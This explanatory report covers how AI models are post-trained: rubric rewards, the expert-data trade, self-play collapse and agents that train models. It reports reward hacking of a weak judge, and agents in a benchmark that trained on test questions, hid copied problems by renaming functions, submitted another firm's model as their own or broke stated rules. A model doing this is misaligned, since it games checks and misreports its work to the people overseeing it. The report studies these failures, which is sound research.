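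Gunjal and colleagues say that even the weakest rubric method clearly beat ratings with a reference answer, but the gap in this table is only 0.3 points. The test also favours rubric training because it scores answers with the same kind of rubric. GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, is a fairer check. Models trained with rubrics on science prompts scored up to a relative 7% higher on it than models trained on bare ratings. This suggests some of the benefit is real, though smaller than the relative gain of up to 31% on HealthBench.

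The choice of judge is also a problem. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the judge both in training and in scoring answers for their main comparison. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study by several of the same researchers, found that models learn to exploit this judge.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three leading models from different companies then scored the same answers against the same rubrics. At regular intervals, the researchers counted the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met but all three outside judges rejected.

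| Judge used in training | Medicine: new credits that were wrong | Science: new credits that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

The weak judge had seemed more accurate before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it wrongly counted criteria as met in 10.3% of all its judgements, compared with 4.8% for the stronger judge. Training then favoured the kinds of answer that the weak judge misjudged. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the stronger judge kept improving to the end.

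Both judges made similar mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, gave credit for claims the answer didn't make, or accepted answers that were on topic but lacked the required detail. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors.

A better judge can't make up for gaps in a rubric. The three outside judges preferred the model trained with the stronger judge when they used the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model when they compared overall quality without them. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics caused this, because they mostly rewarded mentioning things and so encouraged longer answers with more claims. Their evidence is correlational, and all the judges were models, although the panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders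 agree with each other.

Training on expert-written criteria doesn't always make answers longer. In a small experiment on following complex instructions, *Autorubric* (2026) reports that it raised a model's average score from 0.756 to 0.795 while answers became a third shorter. The gain is probably overstated, because the team chose the best of ten saved versions using the same 81 prompts that produced the score. *Judging the Judges* (2026) adds evidence that using a different judge changes the resulting model even when the rubric stays the same.

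Model-written rubrics remain worse than experts' in some respects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark on which replacing model-written criteria with experts' made judges about 27% more accurate. It also cites evidence that a model tends to score answers too generously when using a rubric it wrote itself. In finance, *FinAutoRubric* (2026) tested a rubric-generating system, which reproduced 41% to 81% of experts' criteria with the right values, depending on the benchmark. Experts' rubrics aren't a perfect standard either. On the benchmark with the lowest match, they listed many facts that the question didn't ask for.

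Some subjects are hard to grade with rubrics. Mercor hired comedy writers from the *Harvard Lampoon*, a student humour magazine, to write jokes and rubrics that would make a model funnier. Its chief executive, Brendan Foody, told Gold that this was difficult because people disagree about what is funny.

### The trade in expert data in late 2026

Mercor publishes more figures than its competitors, but most come from the company itself. According to NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each*, Foody claimed annualised revenue of $3 billion on 10 November 2026, based on multiplying the latest month's sales of $250 million by twelve. This figure includes the money that Mercor passes on to contractors.

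The best independent figures come from a financial document obtained by The Information, a technology news site. A Chinese summary by 茄子 (2026), *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, gives Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 as $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% of the revenue came from developers of AI models, and about two thirds of it went to contractors. With growth this fast, Mercor could have reached $250 million in a single month later on, but that figure is still only the company's claim.

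The number of experts depends on whom Mercor counts. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026), the company claims to have a network of more than five million experts "getting paid" to train models. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each. Divided among five million people, the same amount would be 80 cents each, so the larger number must include many who rarely or never work.

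According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Mercor says its average pay is $111 an hour and advertises $110 to $250 for doctors and $60 to $150 for lawyers. At the average rate, $133 pays for a little over an hour's work, so the work is probably a sideline for most of these contractors. AI trainers across the industry average much less, $31 an hour, according to figures Mercor compiled from job sites.

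A task priced at $200 to $2,000 pays for between one and twelve hours of an expert's time at $111 an hour, if two thirds of the price goes to the expert, as at Mercor. That isn't much time to invent a hard problem, solve it, write a rubric and test it.

Surge AI, a competitor that has grown without venture capital, reveals less. Kourabi and Patel estimated its annual revenue at close to $1 billion in January 2026. In September, Dagens PS, citing the magazine Fast Company, reported that revenue had passed $1 billion and that the company had hundreds of thousands of workers.

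Compute costs developers far more than outside data. Transformer puts AI companies' spending on external data at billions of dollars a year, compared with tens of billions on compute. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on compute for research and development in 2026. The last two figures are for different companies, so they don't show the ratio of environment to compute spending at either one.

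Payments to outside companies also don't include the cost of in-house work. OpenAI is building its own data team, according to Kourabi and Patel, and developers use their own compute to generate and check data. Transformer mentions guesses that this work takes around 20% of compute, which would add billions more to the total.

### What the spending shows about dependence

Developers' high spending on expert work shows that they want it, but not how much more capable it makes their models. Barber and Denain's interviewees said that an exclusive task or environment costs four to five times as much as one sold to several developers. The buyer's model learns the same from it either way, so most of the exclusive price is for keeping it from competitors. Developers also spend some of the money on testing models rather than training them.

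Kourabi and Patel offer more direct evidence. They say that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and that post-training and more compute for reinforcement learning therefore account for 18 months of gains. Even if they are right, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the gains came from the experts' work, because post-training combined purchased tasks with more compute, better methods and problems from other sources. To measure this, a developer would have to train the same model twice with the same compute, once with the purchased tasks and once without. The published rubric studies make similar comparisons, but only for small models and a few subjects.

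Data can be essential even though it accounts for a small share of developers' spending. Reinforcement learning requires tasks to train on, however much compute is available.

Tasks also become too easy as models improve. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who writes problems for Surge, told Fast Company that he designs problems he is sure no model will solve for two years, then watches the latest ChatGPT solve them in half an hour. Developers therefore have to keep buying harder tasks, so their spending could keep rising even if each new task improved the models less than the one before.

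## Self-play without human examples, and what keeps it from collapsing

Developers wouldn't have to keep buying harder tasks if a model could set its own. This has worked well in board games. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned Go, chess and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, with no human games to imitate. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), it beat the strongest earlier program in each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while its opponent Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won because it judged positions better, a skill it had learned from its own games.

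Two features of board games make self-play without human examples possible. The opponent is always about as strong as the player, so the games stay informative as both improve. And the rules decide who won, so the program can't earn a win by fooling the grader. Language tasks have neither feature, so a developer has to find a source of problems at the right difficulty and another way to score the answers. The skills the model learns also have to carry over to work that people want done. Even AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game.

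### A Python interpreter in place of the rules

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, used a Python interpreter as the referee. A single model writes a short program and an input for it, and the interpreter runs the program to find the output. Hiding one of these three parts makes a problem, which the same model then tries to solve:

- Given the program and the input, predict the output.
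- Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any input that works counts as correct.
- Given some inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The interpreter tests it on further examples that the model hasn't seen.

A problem enters training only if its program runs without errors, avoids certain packages that could harm the computer, and gives the same output when run twice.

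The model earns a reward for each correct solution. It also earns a reward for proposing useful problems. If $\bar{r}$ is the share of its attempts that solve a problem, the reward for proposing that problem is

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar{r} = 0 \text{ or } \bar{r} = 1 \\ 1 - \bar{r} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A problem solved in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.875, and one solved in four of eight earns 0.5. A problem that the model always or never solves earns nothing. This encourages the model to write problems that are hard but solvable.

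Zhao and colleagues started from a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters that Alibaba had specialised in programming. Training raised its average score on programming tests from 56.6 to 61.6. Its average on mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although this training used only programs. Its overall average of 50.4 was 1.8 points higher than that of the best similar model that other teams had trained on problems collected by people. Gains grew with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion.

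Self-play raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 39.8 to 46.8, while Alibaba's own post-trained version of that model scored 46.7. Self-play therefore only matched ordinary post-training on these tests, though it did so without using the post-training data. As with R1, it's unclear how much of the gain came from new ability and how much from better use of existing ability.

The variety of problems mattered more than training the model to write them. When Zhao and colleagues trained the general-purpose model only to solve problems and not to propose them, its final score fell from 46.8 to 45.4. The score fell to 43.8 when the model couldn't see its earlier problems while writing new ones, and to 43.3 when output prediction was the only kind of problem.

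People may also need to watch what such a loop produces. While reasoning about a problem, a Llama model trained this way once wrote about outsmarting "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues concluded that self-play still requires oversight.

### Majority vote in place of an interpreter

An interpreter can't check a mathematics question written in ordinary language. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used majority vote instead. It made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label that later attempts have to match.

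If a share $\hat{p}$ of the answers agree with the most common one, the Challenger earns

$$r = 1 - 2\left|\hat{p} - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

minus a penalty for writing many similar questions. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. In each round, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the Solver trains on those where between three and seven of its ten answers match.

After three rounds, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score rose from 42.6 to 49.9 on seven mathematics tests and from 26.3 to 31.2 on three general reasoning tests. (The paper's abstract gives gains of 6.5 and 7.5 points, which don't match its results tables.) Two models built from Llama gained only 2 to 3 points in mathematics. Training the Qwen3 model on human-labeled mathematics problems gave an average of about 50.6, so for this model the questions it wrote itself were nearly as useful.

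The labels got worse, however. Huang and colleagues had stronger models check samples of them.

| Round | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini | Average mathematics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 49% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not reported | 42% | 46.5 |

The scores come from a separate analysis, so the third differs slightly from the 49.9 above. The level of accuracy differs between the two judges, but it fell under both.

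Some decline was likely, because the Challenger learns to write harder questions and the filter keeps those the Solver answers inconsistently. If the Solver gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer usually wins the vote, and training then makes the Solver give it more often.

Wrong labels can't be the whole explanation for the falling scores. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 71% of its labels were correct, while the 4-billion-parameter model kept improving until only 49% of its labels were correct. Huang and colleagues suspect that training on self-written material also narrowed the models, as in the collapse experiments with generated text. Results were worse when one model filled both roles. Its scores peaked after the first round, and by the fourth only 34% of its labels were correct.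 *Absolute Zero* also uses one model for both roles, but the interpreter supplies the answers, so the model's overconfidence can't corrupt them.

The "zero data" in both papers' titles refers only to data added after pretraining. AlphaZero started with no knowledge of how people play, but the Qwen models had already learned from huge amounts of human text, and without it they could hardly have written a valid program or a sensible question. How much a model gained from self-play also depended on what it had already learned. The programming version of Qwen2.5-7B started behind the general one in mathematics and finished slightly ahead, while Llama 3.1 8B gained only 3.2 points overall. People also wrote the instructions for proposing problems. R-Zero's Challenger, for example, had to aim for questions that fewer than 30% of advanced high-school students could solve.

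### Separating the data gate from the reward

In *Absolute Zero*, the interpreter determines which problems enter training and which answers earn a reward. In R-Zero, the Solver's votes determine both. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the choice of problems and the rewards separately to find out which one keeps training stable.

They call the first a data gate. It admits a problem to training only if the problem's program runs and gives the same output twice. When the gate is off, anything in the right format enters.

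Rewards are computed from the solver's 16 attempts at each problem. A grounded reward for the solver is 1 if an attempt matches the interpreter's output and 0 otherwise. A self-consistency reward is the share of the 16 attempts that gave the same answer, whether or not it was right. The proposer's reward rises as the solver fails more often. Failures are judged against the interpreter's output if the proposer's reward is grounded, and against the proposer's own answer if it is not.

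Pu and colleagues tested these choices on two tasks, using a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in both roles. In the first, the solver predicts what a short Python function will print for a given input. The second uses a small artificial language with 15 operations on two whole numbers. For example, MAX(x, ADD(x, y)) gives 5 when x is 2 and y is 3. The model couldn't have learned this language in pretraining. Python programs can give different outputs on different runs, but every valid expression in this language has exactly one answer, so the second task shows whether collapse happens without that inconsistency.

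| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Coding accuracy (start: about 14%) | Small-language accuracy (start: about 53%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | True answers | True answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | True answers | Self-consistency | 67% | 63% |
| On | Proposer's own answers | Self-consistency | 67% | 60% |
| Off | True answers | True answers | 0.2% | 50% |
| Off | Proposer's own answers | True answers | 0.6% | 58% |
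| Off | True answers | Self-consistency | 0.2% | 38% |
| Off | Proposer's own answers | Self-consistency | 0.7% | 18% |

With the gate on, the choice of reward made little difference in coding. Even the solver whose reward never used a true answer improved from 14% to 67%, plausibly because when a problem has one clear answer, the right answer is often the most common one, so rewarding agreement mostly rewards correct answers. The model with the gate on also got better at finding inputs and writing programs, two tasks it hadn't practised.

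With the gate off, every coding run collapsed, for two different reasons. With a self-consistency reward, the solver learned to give consistent answers instead of correct ones. Suppose 10 of its 16 attempts give the same wrong answer and the other 6 give the right one. Each wrong attempt gets a reward of 0.625 and each right one gets 0.375, so training makes the wrong answer more likely. Once all 16 agree, every attempt gets the same reward, so the reward can't move the model back toward the right answer. Within about 200 steps, both coding runs with this reward had an average reward of almost 1 and a true accuracy of almost 0.

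Even with a grounded reward, the proposer began writing bad problems, with programs whose output depended on things like random ordering or the way Python displays decimals. The interpreter's output for such a program is partly arbitrary, so rewarding the solver for matching it teaches nothing useful.

Pu and colleagues conclude that removing the gate causes irreversible collapse under any reward. Their coding results support the claim that collapse happens under any reward, but their results for the small language don't, because solvers with a grounded reward stayed near their starting accuracy without a gate. They attribute this to the language itself, which acts as a gate by allowing only clear answers. The improvements with the gate on are uncertain in that language because a score based on 150 problems has a sampling error of about 4 points, but the drop to 18% is far too large to be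 chance.

No reported run restored the gate after the collapse, so whether training can recover is untested. Recovery seems unlikely with a self-consistency reward, because a solver whose answers all agree gets no training signal.

The reward that Pu and colleagues gave the proposer may have made the gate seem more important than it is. Their formula gives the highest reward to a problem that the solver never solves, while *Absolute Zero* gives such a problem no reward. Without the gate, the proposer could therefore increase its reward under their formula by writing ambiguous programs. A run without the gate but with the *Absolute Zero* reward would show how much this mattered.

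### Why a better-informed proposer can make collapse faster

In the ungated coding runs with a self-consistency solver, giving the proposer access to true answers made the collapse happen sooner, though it might seem a useful safeguard. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox.

Their explanation is that a grounded proposer writes cleaner, more regular programs, and the solver's attempts agree most easily on such problems. The solver's reward depends only on this agreement, and it never receives the true answers the proposer knows, so the cleaner problems only make its attempts agree faster. With the gate on, the same pair of rewards worked well.

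The evidence for the paradox is limited to the speed of collapse in coding. In the small language, the solver ended at 38% when paired with a grounded proposer and 18% when paired with an ungrounded one. It would take more models and repeated runs to establish whether the effect is general.

### How much bad data self-play can tolerate

Pu and colleagues tested how strict the gate has to be by letting through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. Neither role's reward used true answers in these coding runs.

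| Failed programs let through | Accuracy at predicting outputs |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| 5% | 66.8% |
| 20% | 65.1% |
| 40% | 0.4% |

At 5%, well before accuracy fell, the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its true accuracy in training grew from 0.16 to 0.44, which was the first sign of trouble. A broader average of several kinds of problem did not show the collapse, because at 40% it was still slightly above its starting level.

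Loosening the gate later didn't help either. In one run, the gate was strict for 150 steps and then let through 5% of failed programs. Accuracy at step 500 was 48.1%, compared with 68.6% for a run that stayed strict. This was much worse than letting through 5% from the start, which is odd and may mean that results vary a lot from run to run.

Errors seem to do less harm when a model trains on a fixed set of problems. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which a grader with up to 15% wrong labels gave most of the benefit of an accurate one. In self-play, bad problems do further damage because they also affect which problems the proposer writes next.

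A strict gate prevents collapse, but it doesn't keep the model improving. In the fully grounded run, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from old problems until about step 440, and then stopped improving. Late in a strictly gated run without grounded rewards, less than 1% of the proposer's output was suitable for training. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding outside problems, which would bring back some of the work that self-play was meant to replace.

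### Running out of new things to learn

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, measured how quickly a model's own problems stop offering anything new. They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds with the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After each round, they trained a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then tested how well it predicted the next round's. If $\bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D)$ is the average penalty per token when the small model from round $t-1$ predicts a dataset $D$, the information gain in round $t$ is

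$$C_t = \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D_t) - \bar{\ell}_{t-1}(D_{t-1})$$

A positive value means the new data contain patterns that the previous round's data didn't. A value near zero means the model is mostly repeating itself.

The gain reached zero in round 3. Accuracy on separate test problems peaked in round 4, and a clear decline began in round 9. Other common warning signs, such as variety of wording, fluctuated without signalling the decline. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend stopping when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. They report the same pattern for five other methods.

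Information gain measures novelty, not usefulness. A batch of broken programs could get a high score because it would also be hard to predict. The measure can be used to detect when a self-play loop has run out of new material, but it can't replace a check on the material's quality.

*Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar plateau when two Qwen math models were trained repeatedly on their own labels. Over three rounds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 37.1 to 40.3 and the 7-billion-parameter model from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds added little or made the models worse. Yu and colleagues suggest that errors in the labels had accumulated.

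Accurate grading doesn't always prevent a model's performance from declining. In *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (Lin, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on a fixed set of programming-contest problems, with a program grading its code. Its success rate on one attempt rose from 25% to 81% in 50 steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. These figures come from a single run, but shorter runs from several random starting points showed the same rise and fall.

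Those shorter runs came in chains of ten, each starting from the model produced by the previous one. The 7-billion-parameter models finished with an average success rate of 11.8% with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning method, and 20.7% with GRPO, the method behind R1. Under both methods, success fell by about 17 points from each run's peak to its end. Basing each run's length on when the previous run had peaked, and continuing from the best saved model, raised the REINFORCE result to 22.2%.

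Lin thinks the model became too narrowly adapted to whatever had earned rewards. The result shows that an outside grader alone may not keep training stable, although this wasn't self-play, because the model didn't write the problems. R1-Zero, a far larger model, kept improving for thousands of steps with program-checked rewards, so the decline isn't inevitable.

### Checking better than producing

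A model can still learn from its own judgement if it recognises good answers more reliably than it writes them. Wang and colleagues cite Song and colleagues, who attribute the decline in self-training to the closing of this gap between generating and checking.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right. Another 25% are wrong in ways that the model notices when it reviews them, and 15% are wrong in ways that it doesn't notice. If it discards every mistake it notices, the share of right answers among the rest is

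$$\frac{0.60}{0.60 + 0.15} = 80\%$$

Training on these answers could therefore raise its accuracy from 60% to about 80%. After that, the model would approve everything it writes, including the 20% that is wrong. Another round of review would change nothing unless the model had also become better at checking.

Majority voting is also a form of checking. R1-Zero's AIME results showed that a model's most common answer can be right more often than a single attempt, so a model can learn from its own majority answers. But once its single attempts usually match the majority, the model has little left to learn from the vote, and by then the majority answer is wrong more often. This could explain why R-Zero improved for a few rounds before declining.

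An interpreter's accuracy doesn't depend on the model's, so it can keep correcting the model even after the model has become much better. In some of the problems in *Absolute Zero*, for example, the model must find an input that produces a given output. Finding one may take many tries, but running the program once shows whether an input works.

In their survey, Chen and colleagues likewise found that systems with stronger checkers improved themselves more. Yu and colleagues found that most self-play research covers subjects where answers are easy to check. There is much less evidence about creative writing or choosing scientific hypotheses, so it's hard to say how well self-play could work for these tasks.

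### Runs that kept improving

Some self-play runs haven't declined. In *Absolute Zero*, the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models' scores on tests like their training problems were still rising after 200 training steps, while the 3-billion-parameter model's scores seemed to level off. The outside signal came from the Python interpreter, which filtered the problems and checked the answers.

*MM-Zero* (2026) applied self-play to models that interpret images as well as text. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds. Average accuracy kept rising over two more rounds, reaching 56.6%. This is evidence against a fixed limit of three or four rounds, but it doesn't rule out a later decline, since the decline Wang and colleagues observed began only in round 9. The model had already been through ordinary post-training before self-play started,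 and another model judged its test answers.

Other methods add human material to the loop. R-Few, introduced in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), shows R-Zero's Challenger a few problems from a human-made collection as examples. It then trains the Solver on problems of medium difficulty from both the Challenger and the collection. SPICE, a related method, draws problems and answers from a large set of documents. Unlike an interpreter, the documents supply facts that the model may not know.

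Human examples can also make a model's problems more varied. Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds each set contained. Without examples, DeepSeek-V4 produced the equivalent of 12 kinds and GPT-5.5 about 11. A collection of just 175 example tasks contained the equivalent of 20, and prompts that drew on a full dataset of examples raised the number to 29. The measure doesn't show whether the added variety was useful for training, but it suggests that even strong models cover a fairly narrow range without examples.

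## AI agents that prepare data and train models

Self-play automates problem writing, but people still choose the training method, look for other data and decide when to stop. AI agents can now attempt that work. An agent is a language model that runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step, often for hours at a time. Chen and colleagues surveyed research on self-improvement and found that people still supervise nearly all the systems studied. A program or a model scores each change, while people audit the results and decide what to release.

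### Ten hours to improve a model

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents can do post-training on their own. Each agent received a pretrained model, a target test, internet access and 10 hours on one H100, a common AI chip, but no training data, code or settings.

The four pretrained models had 1.7 to 4 billion parameters. The seven tests covered contest mathematics, school mathematics, graduate-level science, short Python functions, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing a correctly formed command to another program). Agents were not allowed to train on test questions, change the scoring code or submit a different model. A judge model checked each run for cheating, and any run in which cheating was found received the untrained model's score.

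In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B on HumanEval, a test of writing Python functions. Gemma solved none of the 20 problems the agent first tested it on. The agent searched the web for programming exercises, wrote a filter to remove any that matched HumanEval problems, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Training was only 38% complete when the command timed out nearly six hours later. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, fixed an error caused by a missing file, and raised Gemma's score to 28.7%. A last round with 30,000 examples raised it to 37.3%. The run took 9 hours and 20 minutes and cost $4.62 in model fees.

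In most runs, the agents took demonstrations from public datasets, then spent their time adjusting the data and settings, sometimes through ten versions of the same script. Only Claude models used reinforcement learning, always after training on demonstrations. Sonnet 4.6 used it in a third of its tasks and Opus 4.6 in 3%.

To prepare data, the agents therefore mainly found, filtered and reformatted what others had published. In some tests they had access to OpenAI's models for grading, but the rules forbade using that access to generate training text. PostTrainBench is thus better evidence of how well agents select data than of how well they could create it.

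### How close the agents came to the developers' versions

The best agent in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 23.2% on average. The untrained models scored 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained scored 51.1%. The average gives test $i$ a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{developer}} - s_i^{\text{untrained}}}$$

where $s_i$ is a score on that test. A useful consequence is that an agent's position between 7.5% and 51.1% equals the plain average, over the seven tests, of how much of each gap it closed. Opus 4.6 closed 36%.

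Much of that came from function calling, where it closed 89% of the gap. On the other six tests, it closed an average of 27%, compared with 28% for giving the untrained models a few worked examples in the prompt. Some of the gap also has little to do with ability. The untrained models averaged 8.5% on the science questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they often failed to answer in the required format. A model that learned only to guess in the right format would close about 60% of the gap on those questions. For this reason, Rank and colleagues expect the average to reach about 30% fairly easily, but they think further gains will be much harder.

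Scores have since risen. The version of *PostTrainBench* for the machine learning conference ICML reports a score of 27.9% for the best agent. In November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reported results for newer agents on one of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Alibaba's own version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 15.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| School mathematics | 75.0 | 51.5 | 82.2 |
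| Graduate-level science | 30.5 | 27.7 | 33.3 |
| Python functions | 56.1 | 29.0 | 70.1 |
| Function calling | 93.5 | 47.0 | 84.0 |
| Creative writing | 13.6 | 37.2 | 49.2 |
| Health advice | 27.5 | 32.6 | 29.6 |
| Weighted average | 36.5 | 30.8 | 44.8 |

The untrained model averaged 4.5, so GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap. This is a large improvement on the spring results, but it covers one model instead of four. Results on individual tests can also be erratic. Kimi K3, another agent in the comparison, had the best health score at 34.9 but scored zero on function calling.

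The agents had a narrower task than the developers but far less computing time. Each agent's column shows results from seven models, each trained for a single test, while Alibaba's column shows results from one model that also has to do everything else its users want. An agent that trained Gemma-3-4B only for function calling reached 89%, against 67% for Google's general-purpose version. Developers spend thousands of chip-hours on post-training, whereas the agents had ten.

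### How the agents cheated

The judge model flagged 23 cases of contaminated training data among agents that Rank and colleagues later added to the evaluation. Opus 4.6 accounted for 12 of them, in 84 runs. MiniMax M2.5 used the simplest method, which was to train on the test itself. It loaded all 448 questions from GPQA, a science test, repeated them ten times, and wrote in a code comment that the purpose was to "overfit to GPQA". Opus 4.6 copied test problems into data that it labelled synthetic, and in one case renamed the functions, which made the copying harder to spot.

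Other cases are closer to what developers do when they choose data with a benchmark in mind. Kimi K2.5 read the scoring files for the health test and wrote training examples to match their themes and criteria. Opus 4.6 looked up which function-calling questions its model had failed and wrote examples to address them. It also used a public programming dataset that contained problems derived from HumanEval, a mistake that a careful engineer could make too. The public copy of the function-calling test stores the test questions under the label "train", which makes them easy to mistake for training data, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on them repeatedly.

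Agents broke other rules as well. After several failed training attempts, Kimi K2.5 submitted Alibaba's finished model as its own work. GPT-5.1 Codex Max wrote early in one run that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's models, then did so about four and a half hours later. By then, the instruction had probably dropped out of the model's context window.

Rank and colleagues see a link between capability and cheating because the highest-scoring agent also cheated most often. The evidence for this is thin, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score, 21.6%, and no violations in any run.

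### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Anthropic gave its agents a similar job with stricter controls. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether agents could train small models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training).

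People chose the ten failures and the tests for each. The agents knew the names of three to five tests and received their scores, but never saw the questions. The researchers kept another test secret and used three more to check general ability.

For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read earlier results, proposed a method and wrote a short paper describing it before training began. Another copy of Opus 4.8 checked the code. If it approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result.

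The agents could change the training method and the data. They could not use test questions, copy answers from themselves or another leading model, or have a larger model generate data. They also could not change the tests or the training budget.

The score for each test is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

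The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average would be 57%, but the geometric mean would be 40%. The geometric mean falls to zero if the method makes no progress on even one test, so an agent can't succeed by working only on the easiest one.

The agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap depending on the failure, according to Anthropic. The leading method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the secret test, and the selected methods still helped on models up to 4.7 times larger. The human choice of several different tests seems to have been important, because methods optimised for just one didn't generalise.

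According to Anthropic's summary, the fixes did not degrade capabilities. The paper's more cautious wording, that they largely preserved capabilities, is better because a method could pass the check despite a modest loss. A method failed only if the 95% confidence interval for its score lay entirely below the untrained model's.

About 74% of the methods trained a model partly on its own output. To reduce sycophancy, the agents adjusted the model's internal activity while it answered, then trained it on the resulting less sycophantic answers. The model had no stronger teacher, but test scores gave the agents outside information about which changes worked, so the method wasn't closed self-training. Larger training sets didn't improve the results.

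### Why the comparison with 28 researchers isn't direct

Anthropic also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and their best method did so on all seven failures. On deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while the human proposals closed an average of 20%.

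The agents could test about 150 methods for each failure, whereas the researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas. Choosing the highest of 150 scores also exaggerates the result. If 150 equally good methods each had a typical random error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat this as a direct comparison between agents and researchers. It suggests having people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

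The agents' lower cost is a better argument for that arrangement than the scores are. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, not counting the training hardware, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour.

The team also started 30 runs from human ideas and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The results were about the same. The agents therefore didn't need a person to suggest where to start, but they may still have relied on human ideas, because the agents in both groups had read the same published research.

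### Data for a stronger model

In the last experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. The agent could only create training data, so this was the study's most direct test of automated data work. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

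Anthropic calls the result roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That ratio is hard to interpret, because production training has to cover far more than ten failures. The agent also optimised its data for the same audit that produced the 65% score, so some of that score may be specific to the audit. Even so, the result suggests that a small, well-chosen dataset can fix much of a known, measurable problem.

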